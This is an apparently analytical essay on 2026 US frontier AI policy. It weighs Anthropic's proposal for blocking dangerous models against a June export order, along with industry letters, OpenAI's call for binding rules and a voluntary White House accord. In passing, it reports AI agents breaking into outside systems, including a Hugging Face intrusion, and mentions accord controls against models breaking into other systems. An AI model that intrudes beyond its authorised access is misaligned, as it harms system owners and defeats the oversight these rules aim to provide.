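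Anthropic also lists options for preventing misuse of the power. The agency might have to sue the developer instead of imposing a penalty itself. It might be limited to the four grounds and barred from acting on its own view of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could ask for a fast court review. If a catastrophe was imminent, officials could get a temporary restriction that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

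Lawmakers could combine these options and begin with lighter rules, which makes it hard to tell exactly what Anthropic supports. A law with large fines and no power to stop a model might satisfy the phrase "block or deter", but it would be much weaker than the tests for aircraft and drugs that Amodei invoked, because regulators approve those products before anyone can sell them.

### The June order measured against the proposal

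| Anthropic's proposed test | The June order |
|---|---|
| The developer is large enough to be covered | Anthropic would have qualified |
| The danger falls into one of the four categories | Hacking did; diversion to foreign military intelligence did only if those users wanted the models for attacks or weapons |
| One of the four grounds applies | Officials published no finding that would establish one |
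| Officials restrict a model in use only in extreme cases | They acted three days after launch, over a bypass whose seriousness was in dispute |
| Equally capable models face the same standard | The order named two models from one company, though an official said no rival's model was as capable |
| The developer can get a fast court review | Export law offers little review, and Anthropic did not sue |

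On the public evidence, the order would have failed several of these tests. This is unsurprising, because Anthropic wrote them and had a strong incentive to favour tests that its own products would pass. Still, the company was consistent in opposing the order, since its own proposal would not have supported it.

Under the proposal, officials could still have quickly restricted Fable 5 for a limited time while testers checked, if they had persuaded a court that Amazon's bypass posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The proposal's main gap is in how it handles secret intelligence. Even if the government had good evidence for the reported Chinese access to one of the models, an agency limited to the four grounds could not have acted on it until an evaluator found a significant risk. A better law would let officials present such evidence to a judge in private.

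### The security executives' letter

On 14 June, two days after the order, a group of security specialists asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group, which published its letter at freefable.org. SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security.

The signatories argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wrote that the bypass only let people review code for security problems, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi could also do. They accepted regulation but wanted the rules to be based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and wanted officials to enforce them openly and only as far as public safety required.

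*Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (2026) quotes a letter in which cybersecurity veterans complained that the order had "taken the best models away" from defenders. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, objected that the letter's claims contradict each other. Defenders lost little if other models are nearly as good, and if Anthropic's were much better, the government had more reason to worry about who could use them.

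The signatories could answer that the two claims are about different things. A company with millions of lines of old code may save months by using the best model available, even if a weaker one would find each flaw eventually. According to Anthropic, the bypass had produced only a few results, and weaker models could match them. But this answer holds only if the bypass was as limited as Anthropic said, and most of the signatories had no way to check that.

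Another critic, Davi Ottenheimer, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier described as a threat. Many also had a commercial interest, because they ran or worked for security companies that could use the models in their products. They were not necessarily Anthropic's allies, though. The chief executive of VulnCheck signed, and his company later published one of the bleakest assessments of Project Glasswing. The letter is good evidence that many experienced defenders thought the order did more harm than good, but weaker evidence about what the bypass could do.

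### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On 9 September, a week after confirming Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI asked for binding national rules. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. Lehane wanted Congress to require common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the request includes evaluations that models would have to undergo before deployment.

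Lehane also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but he did not say who could order a company to stop or what evidence they would need. Anthropic's proposal is much more specific on both points. The two companies agree that the rules should apply only to a few large developers and that states should keep legislating until Congress acts.

The timing of OpenAI's request gives some reason for caution about its motives. The company made it after its own agents had broken into outside systems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. Federal rules might reassure investors and customers who had read about those incidents. OpenAI said it made the request because its models had become much more capable, which is also plausible, and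 it could have had both motives.

### The dispute over open models

In July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter in favour of open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the letter presents openness as the path to safety. That argument has some merit, because outsiders can study published weights, and defenders can run an open model on their own computers even if a foreign government cuts off a closed one. But the signatories also stood to gain. Nvidia sells chips for training and running models, so it benefits when more organisations can do either. Meta has published open-weight models for years.

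Meta's leaders disagreed about the risks. According to The Next Web, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' public statements were "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and his chief scientist signed a letter the same day warning that AI might outrun human control.

OpenAI signed the open-weights letter too. Lehane warned that safety law should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and argued that most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier. Most do, but the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier in hacking by only months. If lawmakers exempted open models because they lag behind, a capability that was strictly regulated in a frontier model could appear in an exempt open model months later.

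Anthropic did not sign. Willison notes that Anthropic published its own position three days later, in which Amodei warned about cyberattacks and biological weapons but said that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Its framework contains no such ban. However, the framework's fourth ground for blocking a model considers the developer's safeguards, which users can strip from an open-weight model. An agency could therefore allow a closed model and block an equally capable open one. This difference has a sound safety reason, but the rule would also suit Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed.

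### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried about AI systems taking over the research that produces the next generation of AI. A copy of the signatory list from 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and the total passed 1,200 the next day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

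The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of them wanted only the option of a pause. They turned to government because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing down the better choice, because a company that raced would then get less than 3 if its rival slowed down and less than 0 if its rival raced. A government can impose that penalty on both companies,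 which neither can do to the other.

This supports premise 3, that the state has the authority to restrict risky activities, and it explains why a company might sincerely want a rule that restricts it. But an agreement among leading companies to slow down could also protect them from competition. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes signatories including Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who acknowledged that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems.

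Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dean Ball, the critic of central regulation, who now works at OpenAI, also signed. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one.

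It is hard to tell how many employees agree with the statement. According to a count that thezvi reproduces, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed it by the first evening. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn, and people who hadn't signed within a day may not have seen the statement. The Decoder points out that the signatories disagree with one another. Some oppose stopping AI development, while one OpenAI researcher thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban.

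Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, found the statement too mild. He wrote that some experts put the chance of such a disaster at 2 to 20% and others at over 90%, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed this way about its safety. But stopping one AI developer would not remove the danger as closing a bridge does, because its rivals could continue. The employees asked for international tools for this reason. In their statement, they say little about whether a government should stop a particular release, and they neither support nor condemn the June order.

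### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon, whose warning led to the June order, was not among the signatories. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised four layers of control:

1. Technical controls during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and attempts by a model to break into other systems.
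2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that staff repair any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the process and receive the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. These promises are useful, especially the one about controls during training, which a rule that covers only deployment would not require.

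*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Congress did not pass it, and it gives no agency the power to order compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not provide a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor and still claim to have kept its promise. Even the Federal Trade Commission would struggle to show that a company had broken such a general promise.

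The accord also differs from Anthropic's framework in who learns about a problem. Under the framework, evaluators would publish their reviews, and an agency could act on a bad one. The accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, which has to decide whether to stop a profitable product. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the promises into law over time, but they set no date.

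### The charge that large companies want rules to keep rivals out

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some advocates of AI regulation sincerely feared the technology, while others wanted the government to protect them from startups and open-source developers. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, backs many AI startups. He compared the two groups to the Baptists and bootleggers who, as the economist Bruce Yandle observed, both supported bans on selling alcohol. The Baptists did so on moral grounds, and the bootleggers because a ban removed their legal competitors. On misuse, Andreessen argued that existing laws already punish the crimes people might commit with AI, and that defenders should use AI too. However, the police seldom catch hackers who work from abroad.

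People close to the White House make a similar charge against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Anthropic's thresholds partly address this charge because they exempt small companies entirely, but they do less for a company just large enough to be covered. If testing, audits and reports cost $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. The rules would therefore burden new challengers more than the current leaders.

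The exemption also creates a safety problem, because a small company may one day train a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic suggests a threshold based on capability as a remedy, but this would extend the rules to small companies and make the charge of protectionism more serious. Governments could reduce the conflict by paying to evaluate small developers' models, much as Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding to keep evaluators independent.

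A company can also benefit from a rule that is good for the public. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview, and a law that required the same restraint from competitors would remove that disadvantage. This gives Anthropic a selfish reason to support the law, but it doesn't make the law bad. Opponents of regulation have selfish reasons too, since an investor in startups gains if those startups don't have to pay for audits.

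### The charge that they oppose any rule that binds them

The companies' records partly support the opposite accusation. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that an agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI. In September 2026 it supported several state bills, some of which, by its own account, it had earlier declined to endorse.

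Anthropic also changed its position. In a July 2024 letter, it asked California's legislators to remove most of SB 1047's provisions for enforcement before harm occurred and instead hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. It later judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it. Two years after that letter, Anthropic was asking for a power to block models before they did harm. It attributes its tougher position to models' rapidly growing capabilities, which is a reasonable explanation, though its earlier preference would also have spared it from regulators.

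Both companies have since supported laws that bind them, so the charge that they oppose every binding rule is false. In its policy agenda, OpenAI backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that emphasise transparency and public reporting on catastrophic risks. In September California's governor signed two bills OpenAI had endorsed, on independent evaluators and auditors. But the laws the two companies have supported mostly require them to disclose information or submit to checks, and a company can comply and still release the model it planned to.

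Accepting an unfavorable decision under a rule it supports would be a harder test for a company. No company has faced that test yet, because Congress has passed no such rule. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's June commitments to the government are weak evidence of how a company would respond, since both companies agreed under the threat of export controls.

Until there is such a case, legislators can learn more from the wording that companies propose than from guesses about their motives. They should check who chooses the evaluator, and whether a developer may go ahead when the evaluator can't reach a conclusion. Anthropic's proposal would let the developer choose the evaluator in ordinary cases, and its four grounds would usually let the developer go ahead after an inconclusive evaluation. Both provisions favour the developer, and legislators could change them and keep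 the rest of the proposal.
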